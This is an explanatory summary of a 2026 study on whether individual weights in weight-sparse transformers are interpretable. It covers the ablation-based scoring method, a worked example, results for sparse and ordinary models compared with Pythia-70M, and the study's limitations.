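*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines single weights instead of whole neurons, to find out when each weight matters. The study used two small models, a Python code writer and a simple story writer, whose developers had forced about 98–99% of the weights to be zero during training. It compared them with an ordinary version of the story model and with Pythia-70M.

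Researchers zeroed one feed-forward weight at a time and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

To score a rule $r$, let $L_0$ be the model's normal loss and $\Delta$ the increase when the weight is zero everywhere. Let $L_r$ be the loss when the weight works only where the rule is true, and $L_{\neg r}$ the loss when it works only where the rule is false. Then

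$$\mathrm{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_r - L_0}{\Delta} \qquad \mathrm{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg r} - L_0}{\Delta}$$

$$\mathrm{score} = \min(\mathrm{recovery},\; 1 - \mathrm{inverse})$$

Suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, above the threshold of 0.75 for calling a weight interpretable.

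A rule that is always true would score a perfect 1 without explaining anything. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject rules that hold at more than half of all positions, but this still allows some very broad rules.

They scored each weight's best rule again on new text. The strictest count required the average score over ten separate samples to be reliably high:

| Model | Same text (%) | One new sample (%) | Ten new samples (%) |
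|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. Even in the sparse models, most weights failed the strictest test, but the gap between the two kinds of model is clear. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change how the models ranked. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed.

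Single weights can also show that a label for a whole neuron is too coarse. One neuron in the code model fires mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. A description such as "detects digits" would be correct but omit these distinctions.

The score shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes. The rules can also refer only to nearby tokens, so they can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Some weights that failed may therefore have a clear meaning that the rules couldn't capture.

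The sparse models' results are weak evidence about ordinary models. A neuron with nine inputs is much easier to analyse than one with 1,024. The axes of an ordinary transformer's residual stream are also largely arbitrary, so rotating them would change almost every input weight without changing the neuron's behaviour. Forcing most weights to zero removes much of this freedom, because a rotation would usually make the zero weights nonzero. Sparse training therefore helps to create the single-weight meanings that the researchers found, and the near-zero rates in the two ordinary models are expected without it.
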